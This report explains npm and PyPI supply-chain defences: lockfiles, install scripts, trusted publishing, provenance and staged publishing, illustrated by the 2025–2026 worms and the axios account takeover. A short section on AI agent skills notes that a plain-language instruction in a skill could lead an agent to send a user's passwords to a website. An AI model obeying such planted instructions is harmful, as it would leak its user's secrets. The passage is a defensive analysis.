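# Trusted package registries, verified publishers and internal registries as defences against software supply-chain compromise

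## How package registries work and where trust enters

A package registry is a service that stores reusable pieces of software, called packages, and delivers them to anyone who requests them by name. npm does this for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Both are public, and almost anyone can publish on them. Programs today consist largely of such packages. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, cite an estimate by the software company Synopsys that open-source components make up about 80% of the code in a typical codebase. They put npm's traffic at tens of billions of downloads a week.

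Most packages depend on other packages, which depend on still others. Engineers call the network behind a program its software supply chain, and a supply-chain compromise is an attack on the program through one of its suppliers. An attacker who gains the right to publish one popular package can reach every machine that installs its next release. Central registries made code easy to reuse but, as Kalu and Davis point out, also became single points of control and potentially of failure.

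One defence is to verify who published a release, or which automated process built it. Another is for an organisation to run an internal registry between its machines and the public registries, to control what those machines may install. Both add a check between a package's author and its user.

### From the maintainer to the registry

A maintainer is a person with the right to publish releases of a package. A release is one published version, such as version 1.14.0 of axios, a JavaScript library for exchanging data over the web. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes two ways a release can reach the registry. The maintainer can publish it by hand, or a build workflow, an automated job that usually runs on GitHub Actions, can build the project and upload the result.

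A maintainer who publishes to npm by hand logs in for a two-hour session. An automated workflow has nobody present to log in, so many projects give it a publishing token, a stored string of characters that npm accepts in place of a username and password. Anyone who has the token can publish as the maintainer who created it. The maintainer can set limits on the token, including which packages it covers and which network addresses may use it, according to npm's *About access tokens*. Tokens that can publish last at most 90 days, according to *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) from GitHub, which owns npm. The maintainer can also let a token skip two-factor authentication, the extra proof of identity that npm otherwise asks for, even if the account or package has a rule requiring it. Unattended publishing needs this exemption, but the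 exemption also makes the token more valuable to attackers.

Until the summer of 2026, a thief could use such a token not only to publish but also to take over the account, create more tokens and add a new maintainer, as GitHub explains in *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). The other three actions now require a person to pass a two-factor check, but publishing still does not. In *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), GitHub says it plans to end direct publishing with these tokens around January 2027. After that, a token will be able to upload a release only to a waiting area, where a maintainer must approve it with a second factor. Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token because the workflow proves its identity with a short-lived credential.

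When someone uploads a package, the registry checks their credential and the version number, but no reviewer reads the code before it goes live. The registry refuses a version number that already exists, and npm never allows reuse, even after the release is removed. So an attacker cannot change the contents of axios 1.14.0. They have to publish a new version, such as 1.14.1, and whether a project installs it depends on how that project chooses its versions.

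### Version ranges and lockfiles

A JavaScript project lists the packages it needs in a file named package.json. When a programmer adds a package, npm by default writes down a range of acceptable versions rather than an exact one. Suppose a small weather site has this line:

`"axios": "^1.14.0"`

Under the rule in npm's *semver*, the caret permits any change that leaves the leftmost non-zero number alone, so the line means "at least 1.14.0 and below 2.0.0". Authors are supposed to raise the first number only when they break compatibility, so the site should be able to take any later 1.x release without rewriting its own code. Authors follow this convention voluntarily, and it does not address security.

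On 30 March 2026 a fresh install of the weather site's packages would have fetched axios 1.14.0. Early the next day an attacker published a malicious 1.14.1 from the lead maintainer's account. SANS, a security training institute, gives the period of exposure as 00:21 to 03:15 UTC. If the site's build server had run `npm install` at 01:00 UTC with no lockfile, it would have installed 1.14.1, the newest release in the allowed range, even though nobody at the site had changed any code or asked for an update. Projects on the older 0.x line would not have received 1.14.1, and the caret allows them a narrower range, so ^0.30.3 excludes 0.31.0. But the attacker also published a malicious 0.30.4, which ^0.30.3 allows.

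A lockfile, which records what an earlier install fetched, would have kept the weather site on 1.14.0. npm's lockfile, `package-lock.json`, lists an exact version, a download address and a hash for every package, including the indirect ones. The hash is a short fingerprint of the package's contents that changes if the contents do. `npm install` uses the recorded version as long as it still fits the range in `package.json`, even if a newer version has come out. `npm ci`, a stricter command suited to build servers, stops with an error if the two files disagree and never rewrites either one.

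Eventually, though, someone has to update. A programmer who ran `npm update` on the weather site during those three hours would have moved the lockfile to 1.14.1, with a valid hash. SANS therefore told organisations to search their lockfiles for the malicious versions. A matching hash shows that a file has not changed but, as Kalu and Davis note, it does not show who made it. Package authors cannot pin dependency versions for their users either, because npm has ignored lockfiles shipped inside packages since version 12, released in July 2026. Only the installing project's own lockfile counts.

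### Install scripts

A package can include install scripts, which are commands that run during installation. Some packages need them, mostly to compile C or C++ components for the user's machine. Before version 12, npm ran these scripts for every package it installed, including indirect dependencies that the programmer had never heard of.

The axios attacker relied on a script that ran during installation. According to *npm's defaults are bad* (2026), a blog post from the day of the attack, the attacker first published a harmless package called plain-crypto-js, then, eighteen hours later, a second version with a malicious script, and then an axios release that listed the package as a dependency. SafeDep's *axios Compromised* reports that the attacker made a single change to axios's package.json and left its source files alone, so someone who read the axios code would have found nothing wrong.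 The script downloaded a remote-control program for Windows, macOS or Linux with the permissions of whoever had started the installation, and the application using axios did not have to run.

In npm 12, install scripts stay off unless the project approves them package by package. The block also covers packages that have no script of their own but contain a file that makes npm start a compiler, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). Two other installers, pnpm and Bun, had already switched scripts off by default. The change slows attacks considerably. According to GitHub's review of its recent defences, attackers used install scripts to steal credentials at once instead of waiting for a program to load the package. Malicious code in the body of a package still runs when a program loads it, and machines with older versions of npm still run the scripts.

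### Three questions about a release

The registry's record for axios 1.14.1 correctly named the lead maintainer's account as the publisher, but someone else was using the account. The release had bypassed the project's usual workflow and lacked provenance, a signed record of the repository, commit and workflow that produced a release. The registry provided no information about whether the release was safe to run.

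Verifying a package's publisher or build does not show that the package is safe. A "verified publisher" is one whose identity, domain or build workflow the registry has checked, and that check does not cover the code. npm's *Generating provenance statements* says that provenance gives developers a reliable link to the source and build instructions but does not guarantee the absence of malicious code. Someone still has to inspect what the link leads to. *Build Provenance for All Package Registries*, from the OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, gives much the same warning.

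Registries also differ in how much they record. Santos-Grueiro sampled packages with regular releases from five registries. npm listed a publishing account for every sampled package, and 43% had at least one release with provenance, a signed record of how the release was built. PyPI listed a publisher for 40% of packages, because it does so only for uploads that carry such a record. Even on npm, software often cannot verify how a release was built. To find out whether a release is safe, somebody has to read the code, scan it, run it in isolation, or wait while others do so. An internal registry gives an organisation one place to do that work before its own machines install anything.

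### Four kinds of attack

The crudest attack exploits trust in a name and requires no theft. The attacker registers a package whose name resembles a well-known one and waits for programmers to mistype it or mistake it for the original. Tafani-Dereeper (2026) observed in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* that plain-crypto-js imitated the package crypto-js in this way. Nobody had to mistype anything, however, because the malicious axios release pulled it in as a dependency. The attacker presumably chose the name to look unremarkable in a list of dependencies.

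An attacker with a stolen account or publishing token exploits the registry's reliance on credentials. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 documented incidents of this kind between 2018 and 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI, which involved 41 malicious releases. The attacker held only a publishing token in six incidents and the maintainer's account in the other six. Because the sample comes from public write-ups, the even split is weak evidence of how common each type is. Attackers often use phishing, but their methods can be far more elaborate. In *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, Solar Designer (2026) quotes the axios maintainer's account of an impersonation that involved a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting and gave the attacker control of the maintainer's computer.

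Other attackers exploit the trust a project places in its automated build workflows. GitHub describes a common first step, the "pwn request". Anyone can propose a change to a public project, and some workflows automatically run the proposed code inside the project's build system. That code can then tamper with cached files that a more privileged workflow, such as the one that publishes releases, will later use. In June 2026, GitHub changed its defaults to make both the pwn request and the cache tampering harder.

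Users of a package also have to trust that the person with the right to publish it won't abuse that right. In 2018 the creator of event-stream, a popular npm package, handed it over to a volunteer, who used the publishing rights to add a dependency designed to steal bitcoin from users of one wallet application.

The table sets each attack against what an installer could learn from the registry's records. In every row the release is unsafe.

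| Attack | Who published it? | How was it built? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | The attacker's own account, under a name few people would check | Possibly a genuine record, pointing to the attacker's own repository |
| Stolen account or token | The real maintainer's account | The project's usual provenance may be missing |
| Hijacked build workflow | The project's usual publisher | A genuine record of the usual workflow |
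| Malicious author | The real maintainer | A genuine record, if the project normally has one |

A missing record can expose an attacker who has the maintainer's credentials but no access to the workflow. Checks on the publisher and build don't detect a hijacked workflow or a malicious author. An attacker who controls the workflow can publish with the usual evidence, so Santos-Grueiro excludes hijacked workflows from the study's threat model.

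### Skills and plugins

AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks using software tools, now have their own packages. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular task. A plugin is a larger bundle that can contain skills, commands, connections to outside tools, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. Users install both from marketplaces, which are catalogues similar to package registries.

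Agent skills are distributed much as packages are. A stranger publishes one, a catalogue lists it, a user picks it by name, and a later version may replace it. A skill's scripts and hooks can run with the user's own permissions, as install scripts did under the old npm default, and each of the four attacks has an obvious counterpart for skills. But an agent also acts on a skill's written instructions, so a plain English sentence telling it to send the user's saved passwords to a website could do the same harm as a malicious script. A rule that blocks scripts would not block that sentence.

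## npm trusted publishing: tying releases to a known build workflow

Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored publishing token. A maintainer registers a build workflow as an allowed publisher of a package, and the workflow proves its identity to the registry for every release. npm has offered this since July 2025.

### How a workflow gets permission to publish

Suppose a maintainer builds a package called tide-tables from the GitHub repository harbour/tide-tables. In the package's settings on npm, she enters the owner (harbour), the repository and the name of the workflow file, here `publish.yml`. She can also name a GitHub environment, which can hold a job until someone approves it. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, npm does not check these details when she saves them, so she learns of a spelling mistake only when a release fails. The package must also already exist on npm,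 so she has to publish its first version another way.

A later release goes through these steps:

1. The maintainer marks a commit as version 2.1.0, and GitHub starts `publish.yml` on one of its own machines. The file includes the line `id-token: write`, which allows the job to request proof of its identity.
2. GitHub gives the job an identity token. The token follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service vouch for an identity to another; many "sign in with Google" buttons use it for people. This token describes a workflow run. It lists the repository, the workflow file and the service meant to receive it, and GitHub signs it.
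3. npm's command-line tool sends the token to the registry, which checks the signature and compares the details with those the maintainer registered.
4. If they match, npm issues a publishing credential, and the tool uses it to upload version 2.1.0. The credential expires within minutes, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026).

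An attacker who later searches the project's settings or the maintainer's laptop will find no npm token for tide-tables. Someone who gets into the workflow while it runs has a better chance of stealing a token. npm's documentation overstates the protection when it says the short-lived tokens "cannot be extracted or reused". In the 2026 TanStack compromise, attackers extracted an identity token from a build machine's memory, as VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* reports.

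After a maintainer registers a workflow, npm still accepts releases made with tokens or by hand. This is in npm's current documentation and contradicts GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), which said npm would "only accept publishes from the specific workflow you've authorized". To block tokens, the maintainer of tide-tables has to select a separate setting, "Require two-factor authentication and disallow tokens". Even then, a person who logs in and passes the second check can publish without the workflow.

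In step 3, npm checks the workflow's filename but not the branch it came from. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes how attackers used this gap against Red Hat's packages in June 2026. If one workflow calls another to publish, npm checks the name of the calling workflow.

### A flaw in how npm identified repositories

Until October 2026, npm could also mistake one repository for another. GitHub gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but for a newly registered publisher npm compared only the name, and a name on GitHub can pass to a different owner.

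Suppose a maintainer whose account was called harbour had registered the repository tide-tables with npm as a trusted publisher, never published from it, and then renamed the account seaport. A stranger could have opened a new account called harbour, created a tide-tables repository containing a file named `publish.yml`, and received permission to publish the package. The release would have had valid provenance, pointing to the stranger's repository under the maintainer's old name.

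Researchers at Bloom Security found the flaw, tested it on a package of their own and reported it to GitHub on 6 June 2026. They counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. GitHub already withholds some busy repository names from reuse, and Bloom says it left those out of its count. Nobody knows whether an attacker had already used the flaw.

GitHub released a fix on 2 October. A new registration now lapses unless the workflow publishes successfully within 48 hours, and that first release ties the registration to the repository's permanent identity. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm now also rejects identity tokens from workflows triggered by issue comments, which almost anyone can post on a public project. npm had already restricted the trigger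 behind many of the "pwn requests" described earlier. GitHub did not tell Help Net Security whether it had also tied older registrations to permanent identities.

### How npm signs and records provenance

When a GitHub Actions or GitLab workflow uses trusted publishing, npm also produces provenance automatically if both the package and its repository are public. Releases built on CircleCI, another build service, get no provenance. GitHub's *npm provenance public beta* (2023) introduced provenance in April 2023, before trusted publishing was available. A workflow that still uses a stored token can produce it by adding an option to the publish command, so a package with provenance does not necessarily use trusted publishing.

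Signing software has traditionally meant guarding a private key for years. npm avoids this with Sigstore, a free public signing service that issues certificates for a single use. According to OpenSSF's account of the design, the npm tool requests another identity token from the build service, addressed to Sigstore, and generates a new pair of cryptographic keys. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that binds the key to the details of the workflow run.

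The tool then signs a record of the build, enters it in Rekor (Sigstore's public log) and discards the private key. It uploads the package with the record, signatures and log entry. Before accepting the upload, the registry should verify the signatures, confirm that it supports the build service, and check that the hash in the record matches the package. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) and Santos-Grueiro together describe the record's main fields.

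| Part of the record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Package name, version and hash | Which exact file the record covers |
| Source repository and commit | Which version of the source code the workflow started from |
| Workflow file, with its branch or tag | Which set of build instructions ran |
| Fulcio certificate | That a recognised build service vouched for these details |
| Rekor entry | That the signature existed by a certain time, in a log open to the public |
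| npm's publish attestation | That the registry accepted this version from an authorised publisher |

The commit identifies only the source code at the start of the job. During the build, the workflow can download other files, and so can an attacker who has compromised it. No field identifies a person. OpenSSF deliberately left out human identity because authenticating people and judging their intentions is a much harder problem.

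The record is also of little use until someone checks it against the source they expected. The command `npm audit signatures` verifies the signatures on a project's installed packages and counts how many have provenance, but it would pass a package with valid provenance from the wrong repository. Sigstore's *cosign Verification of npm Provenance, GitHub Artifact Attestations, and Homebrew Provenance* shows a stricter check, in which the user specifies the repository and workflow that should have produced the file. Few people will do this for hundreds of indirect dependencies.

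OpenSSF recommends that once a package has been published with provenance, the registry reject later releases without it, unless the maintainers have announced the change in advance. npm evidently does not apply that rule, since it accepted the malicious axios releases, which lacked provenance.

### The SLSA build levels

npm's provenance follows a format from SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. SLSA also grades how far anyone can rely on such a record. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

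- **Build L0** has no requirements.
- **Build L1** requires a record of how the build took place. The record may be incomplete and unsigned, and SLSA calls it trivial to forge.
- **Build L2** requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record. Anyone who alters the package afterwards breaks the match with the signature.
- **Build L3** requires the service to stop one run from influencing another, and to keep its signing secrets out of reach of the build steps that the project writes.

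The L3 requirements rule out real weaknesses, such as the cache tampering between runs that GitHub restricted in June 2026. According to SLSA, L3 should also greatly reduce the damage from stolen upload credentials, because the thief would have to break into the build to forge a matching record. This helps only if the registry or the installer requires such a record. The levels grade the build and not the code that goes into it, so a well-protected service will still build a malicious commit correctly and record it accurately.

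### The stolen tokens of 2025

GitHub at first planned to let trusted publishing spread at its own pace. In August 2025, within a month of the launch, an attacker used a stolen publishing token to release eight malicious versions of nx, a widely used JavaScript build tool. According to Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, these versions lacked the provenance that earlier nx releases had. npm accepted them anyway because the token was valid.

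The Shai-Hulud worm followed in September. When a developer installed an infected package, its install script searched the machine for npm tokens and other credentials. The worm then used the stolen credentials to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages, and it spread in the same way from anyone who installed those. It could spread as fast as automated publishing allowed, because each stolen token gave it access to more packages and nobody had to approve a release.

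SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 compromised packages and more than 500 malicious versions. GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September. It says it removed more than 500 packages, but the likeliest explanation is that it was counting versions. A second wave came in November.

After the first worm, GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) proposed allowing only three ways to publish: by hand with two-factor authentication, with a token that lasts seven days, or through trusted publishing. It also promised to replace the six-digit codes that many maintainers used as a second factor with FIDO, a standard for security keys and similar devices. A phishing page can trick someone into typing a code, but a FIDO login works only at the site address where it was registered.

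Maintainers broadly supported the plan, but *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub's New npm Security Plan* (Gooding, 2025) reports that they worried about automated workflows, support for large companies and the handling of tokens. In October, GitHub adopted a looser limit on token lifetimes than it had proposed. New publishing tokens lasted seven days by default, and maintainers could choose up to 90 (GitHub, *Strengthening npm security*, 2025). This was still a large change because npm had previously set no maximum.

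In November, npm stopped issuing its older "classic" tokens, and on 9 December it revoked those still in use. The replacement tokens could have the exemption from two-factor authentication described earlier, and GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) told maintainers to consider this exemption for automated workflows.

In May 2026 a worm of the same kind, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, hit packages connected with AntV, a family of data visualisation tools. The security company Socket counted 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, published in about an hour and all tied to a single maintainer account. SafeDep counted 637 versions of 317 packages, published in 22 minutes. On 19 May npm cancelled every token that could both write to packages and skip two-factor authentication. VPNCentral reports that some automated releases failed until maintainers supplied new tokens. This disabled any of those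 tokens that had already been stolen, but maintainers could create replacements with the same exemption.

### Staged publishing and the current rules

Three days later, npm made staged publishing generally available. A workflow uploads a finished release to a queue, where nobody can install it, and a maintainer approves or rejects it after passing a two-factor check. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining staged publishing with trusted publishing. The workflow's identity token can put a release in the queue but cannot approve it.

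This addresses the weakness that both the worms and the TanStack attackers exploited, which was that a machine could publish with no person involved. How much it helps depends on what the person checks. A maintainer who finds 20 releases in the queue that she didn't start will presumably reject them. But if an attacker has tampered with the build of a release she was expecting, the queue will show the right version number, and she would have to inspect the package itself to notice the tampering.

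npm gives her some help. It scans each release for malware, and since September 2026 a maintainer cannot approve a staged release until the scan has finished. The scanner has to be cautious, however. GitHub says people publish more than 30,000 packages a day on npm, so wrongly flagging even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases. A human reviewer therefore confirms each detection before GitHub acts.

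New trusted publishers can only stage releases unless the maintainer also allows direct publishing, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Workflows registered before 20 May 2026 kept permission to publish directly, so their maintainers get the safer default only if they change their settings.

The table gives the rules as of October 2026 and GitHub's plan for January 2027. On 18 September, npm introduced a stage-only token for projects that cannot yet move to trusted publishing.

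| Who or what publishes | Can it publish directly? | Planned from about January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A logged-in maintainer | Yes, with a second factor | No change |
| A token that skips two-factor authentication | Yes, for at most 90 days | Staging only |
| A stage-only token | No | No change |
| A trusted publisher | Only if its settings allow it | No change |

An attacker can still do harm with a stolen stage-only token. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) warns that such a token can mark versions as deprecated and move dist-tags, the labels that determine which version npm installs when a user does not specify one. The attacker could not release new code with the token, but could point the label `latest` at an old version with a known vulnerability.

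Other changes removed reasons to keep any token. A package can now have up to ten trusted publishers, so one workflow can publish test versions and another stable ones. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) describes a setting that lets maintainers allow those workflows to move dist-tags too. Previously, projects that had otherwise stopped using tokens had to keep one to do this.

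npm has changed its account rules more modestly. Since June 2026, it has frozen a high-impact account for 72 hours when someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code, giving the real owner time to object. During the freeze, the account keeps full read access but cannot publish. In late July, npm also stopped tokens that skip two-factor authentication from changing a package's trusted publishers. Before that, a thief with such a token could have registered their own workflow and kept access after the token expired.

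### PyPI, crates.io and the extent of adoption

PyPI pioneered trusted publishing in April 2023, more than two years before npm, and its exchange of identity tokens works in much the same way. PyPI also stores signed attestations that link a file to the workflow that uploaded it. crates.io, the registry for the Rust language, added trusted publishing in July 2025, the same month as npm. It records the repository, workflow run and commit behind an upload but provides no signed attestation, so users have to trust the registry's record. A crates.io project can, however, refuse uploads made with tokens, much as an npm package can.

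In Santos-Grueiro's samples, 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages had a signed record on at least one release, so PyPI apparently has no lead despite starting earlier. In the crates.io sample, 13% of packages had a trusted publishing record.

Popular npm packages are much more likely to have signed provenance than randomly chosen ones. In three pooled samples, 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of random ones had it, though the samples are small enough that the true gap could be anywhere from about 13 to 37 percentage points. Both figures probably overstate how common provenance is across npm, because a package needed at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026 to qualify. That requirement excludes packages that nobody has updated since early 2023, which cannot have provenance. In one of the samples, 13.7% of the random candidates met the requirement, compared with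 half of the popular ones.

These figures measure provenance, not how many packages rely on trusted publishing alone or how many have turned on the setting that refuses tokens, which matters more for security. Packages that publish one release with provenance also don't always do so for the next. Of 188 packages across the registries whose stable releases had ever carried a signed record, 19 later published a stable release without one.

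The choice of build service is no longer much of an obstacle to trusted publishing. When npm added support for CircleCI in April 2026, GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) estimated that the scheme covered a large majority of npm's publishers. Projects that build on their own machines still can't use it, because npm accepts only workflows that run on the build services' computers.

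### Which attacks trusted publishing stops

Trusted publishing is a defence against stolen tokens, and a good one if the maintainer also configures npm to refuse tokens. Refusing tokens would have kept out the attackers in half of the twelve incidents Santos-Grueiro examined. It would also make it much harder for a worm like Shai-Hulud to spread, since most of the credentials it collects from a developer's machine would no longer work on npm.

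Trusted publishing does not protect against lookalike names or malicious authors, and by itself it does not stop a hijacked workflow. Santos-Grueiro's census of npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 includes 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that were published through the project's own trusted publisher, under 3% of the 4,229 malicious versions in the census. The share could well grow as tokens become scarcer, because attackers will have more reason to attack the workflow. Staged publishing is npm's main defence against this, with the limits described above.

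Trusted publishing protects only partly against a stolen account. An attacker who has a maintainer's login and can pass the two-factor check can publish by hand, approve a staged release or register a different workflow. Having a trusted publisher does not prevent this, and axios was compromised despite having one. However, anyone who checks provenance may notice a release that lacks it.

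## The axios compromise of March 2026: a stolen maintainer account

On 31 March 2026 an attacker used the npm account of Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios, to publish two malicious releases. Axios already used trusted publishing for its main 1.x line, but this did not stop the attacker, because Saayman's account could still publish without that workflow.

### How the attacker took over the account

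The approach began about two weeks earlier. In his post-mortem, which Solar Designer copied to a security mailing list, Saayman says someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace. It had the company's branding, channels full of links to LinkedIn posts, and profiles of staff and other open-source maintainers. A Microsoft Teams call followed, apparently with several people on it. During the call, Saayman saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He assumed it had to do with Teams and installed the update, which gave the attacker remote control of his computer.

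Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group it now calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, previously UNC1069 (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026, *Batten Down Your Packages*). Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* describes the group as financially motivated. The group approached other maintainers of popular JavaScript packages in much the same way, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that those attempts failed.

Nobody has established which credential the attacker used to publish. Saayman had two-factor authentication enabled. He later said that the attacker had enough access to steal sessions or cookies from his browser, and Tafani-Dereeper reports that Saayman also suspected that a recovery code was involved, a backup code for people who have lost their second factor. Trend Micro's *Axios NPM Package Compromised* says instead that the attacker used a stolen publishing token. The project's older 0.x line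 still relied on a long-lived token, which could have been stolen.

SecurityWeek quotes Huntress as saying that even the 1.x workflow supplied a stored token alongside its identity token, and that npm uses the stored token when it has both. If so, axios had never really used trusted publishing. But according to npm's documentation, its tool tries the identity token first, and the registry lists GitHub Actions as the publisher of 1.14.0. Huntress may still be right that the workflow also supplied a stored token.

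### Three hours on npm

The attacker published the malicious version of plain-crypto-js, the package that carried the malware, at 23:59 UTC on 30 March. According to Trend Micro, automated scanners flagged it six minutes later. Sixteen minutes after that, npm still accepted axios 1.14.1, which had plain-crypto-js as a dependency. VentureBeat reports that Huntress saw the first infections within 89 seconds of the malicious package going live. The attacker released axios 0.30.4 at about 01:00.

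Around the same time, people began reporting the compromise on the project's GitHub page. The attacker also controlled Saayman's GitHub account and used it to delete the reports. Another maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, saw what was happening but had lower permissions than the stolen account. "I'm a collaborator, not an admin. I can't revoke his access," DigitalBrainJS wrote in a comment quoted by Trend Micro. The attacker could also undo any repair.

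At 01:38 DigitalBrainJS proposed a workflow to deprecate the bad versions, warned users about the deleted reports, and contacted npm directly. npm removed both releases at 03:15 and revoked the tokens. Saayman first responded about an hour later. Although a second maintainer was awake and knew about the attack, the project had to wait for npm's staff to end it.

Huntress found that at least 135 of its customers' computers contacted the attacker's servers. Google helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries. OpenAI downloaded the malicious axios in a workflow used to sign Mac applications, and had to replace the certificates that identify ChatGPT Desktop, Codex and Atlas as its own software.

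### The records of 1.14.0 and 1.14.1

npm keeps a record of each release, including who published it and who the package's maintainers were at the time. The table combines those records with what researchers found in the packages and the GitHub repository.

| | 1.14.0 (legitimate) | 1.14.1 (malicious) |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | GitHub Actions | Saayman's account |
| Trusted publisher | GitHub, with the ID of the project's registration | None |
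| Provenance | Yes | None |
| Source commit | Listed | None |
| Saayman's email address | His Gmail address | A Proton Mail address belonging to the attacker |
| Axios source code | The project's own | Identical to 1.14.0 |
| Dependencies | The usual ones | The usual ones and plain-crypto-js |

Anyone who compared the two records would have had good reason to hold the new release until someone had asked the project about it. According to Trend Micro, the main 1.x line had always come from the workflow. This release was published by hand from an account with a new email address, and it had no matching commit or tag on GitHub. These signs don't prove malice, because maintainers sometimes publish by hand when a workflow breaks, and legitimate projects sometimes drop provenance from one release to the next.

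The evidence against 0.30.4 was weaker. Earlier 0.x releases also depended on a stored token, so someone comparing 0.30.4 only with those releases would probably not have found the missing trusted publisher odd. They would have had to notice the new email address or the new dependency.

### Why npm accepted the release

Setting up a trusted publisher leaves the older ways of publishing open, so npm confirmed only that Saayman's account had the right to publish axios and did not check whether the release had been published in the usual way.

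The project could not simply have set npm to refuse tokens, because that setting covers the whole package and would also have blocked the 0.x releases. Optimism, a company that develops blockchain software, cites axios in recommending the setting to other publishers as the way to prevent attacks through a maintainer's laptop. Optimism is right if the attacker used a token. But the setting still allows publishing by hand with a second factor, which an attacker with a live session and a recovery code might well have managed.

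Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* reports that a contributor to the post-mortem discussion complained that npm offered no way to accept releases only from trusted publishers. The axios project has since said it will remove its remaining long-lived credentials, which would prevent publishing with a stolen long-lived token but still allow manual publishing.

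Installers did not stop the release either. The npm client does not require provenance by default, even when a package's previous release had it. Another installer, pnpm, can refuse a release that has weaker evidence than earlier releases had.

### Who published, and whether they meant to

The campaign also targeted Matteo Collina, who maintains widely used Node.js packages. He received a Slack invitation and then a request to install "review software". He ignored the request because he was busy and it seemed slightly odd. He admits he might have clicked if he'd had more time.

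In *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), Collina argues that trusted publishing checks who published a release but not whether that person meant to publish it. A registry has some chance of detecting an attacker who uses a stolen password, but an attacker working through the maintainer's own computer and open sessions looks like the maintainer. Collina thinks stronger proof of identity does not help against the second attacker because the identity is correct.

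The axios 1.x line used trusted publishing, but the malicious release had no provenance. Collina wrongly implies that axios had not used trusted publishing, and says that if it had, provenance would have confirmed Saayman as the publisher of the malicious release. Provenance does not identify people, so it would not have named him. Collina also calls provenance "worse than useless" in such attacks because it lends malware credibility, but in this case its absence was one of the clearest warnings available.

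His distinction still holds despite the correction. The attacker had administrator rights on GitHub as well as control of the npm account, and could probably have added plain-crypto-js to the source code and let the usual workflow publish it, unless the project had safeguards that an administrator could not override. Version 1.14.1 would then have had valid provenance identifying the right repository and workflow, even though Saayman had not intended the change or the release.

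### Banning direct uploads

VentureBeat argues that npm could have caught the attack before it reached the registry, either by requiring provenance and disabling manual publishing or by requiring more than one person to sign a release. A ban on manual publishing would certainly have stopped the attacker's upload. To get around the ban, the attacker would have had to go through GitHub and leave a public commit adding an unfamiliar package to one of the most popular JavaScript libraries.

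That makes the attack harder, but perhaps not by much. A workflow can publish within minutes of a commit, and this attacker was already deleting warnings from the project's page. The commit would have given investigators a better trail, but it would have protected users only if someone had noticed it, or had to approve it, before the workflow finished.

A ban also offers little protection if an attacker can lift it. A maintainer can add and delete trusted publishers in a package's settings, so an attacker with the same rights could register a workflow in their own repository as a trusted publisher. npm has since added a second-factor check for such changes, but it may not stop an attacker who has the maintainer's computer and recovery codes.

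### Requiring a second approver

Collina proposes that a second maintainer should have to review and approve every release of a package in the top 0.1% by downloads. He says this would have kept the malicious axios releases off npm, and he is probably right, because the attacker would have had to deceive two people on the same project. The campaign's record suggests that this is hard, since several known targets did not fall for it. However, people who refused are more likely to come forward than people who have not noticed an infection.

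The rule would also have suited DigitalBrainJS's position, because a second maintainer can withhold approval from a stolen account's releases even without the power to expel that account.

npm's staged publishing looks similar but does not require two people. Any maintainer with publishing rights can approve a staged release, including the one who uploaded it. GitHub recommends approving releases from a trusted device. Saayman's computer was presumably such a device until the attacker took control of it. Someone who could pass the second check from there could approve their own release, or skip the queue and publish by hand.

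Many important packages have only one maintainer. Collina accepts that requiring a second approver would be difficult for them, but argues that they are already a risk and that the community can find a second person once a package becomes widely used. The requirement would also slow urgent security fixes, particularly when the two maintainers live in different time zones.

An attacker who steals one maintainer's account can get around a two-person approval rule if that account can add maintainers or turn the rule off by itself. For example, they could add a second account of their own and use it to approve the release. Changes to the maintainer list and publishing settings would therefore also need two people, or a delay long enough for the other maintainers to object.

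### What the stolen account could still change

npm's 72-hour freeze now provides such a delay for some changes to an account. The attacker had replaced Saayman's email address before publishing 1.14.1, presumably so that npm's messages would not reach him. GitHub's *npm adds preventive account protection for high-impact accounts* (2026) describes recent attacks that followed this pattern: the attacker changes the email address, creates a new token and publishes. Had the freeze existed in March, the address change would have stopped the attacker from publishing or creating tokens until it ended, and npm would have sent an alert to the old address. Someone in control of Saayman's computer might have been able to read and delete that alert, but could not have published any sooner.

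In September npm extended the freeze on recovery-code sign-ins to every account, according to GitHub's *npm extends recovery-code security holds to all accounts* (2026). If Saayman's suspicion about a recovery code was correct, the attacker would have triggered the freeze twice.

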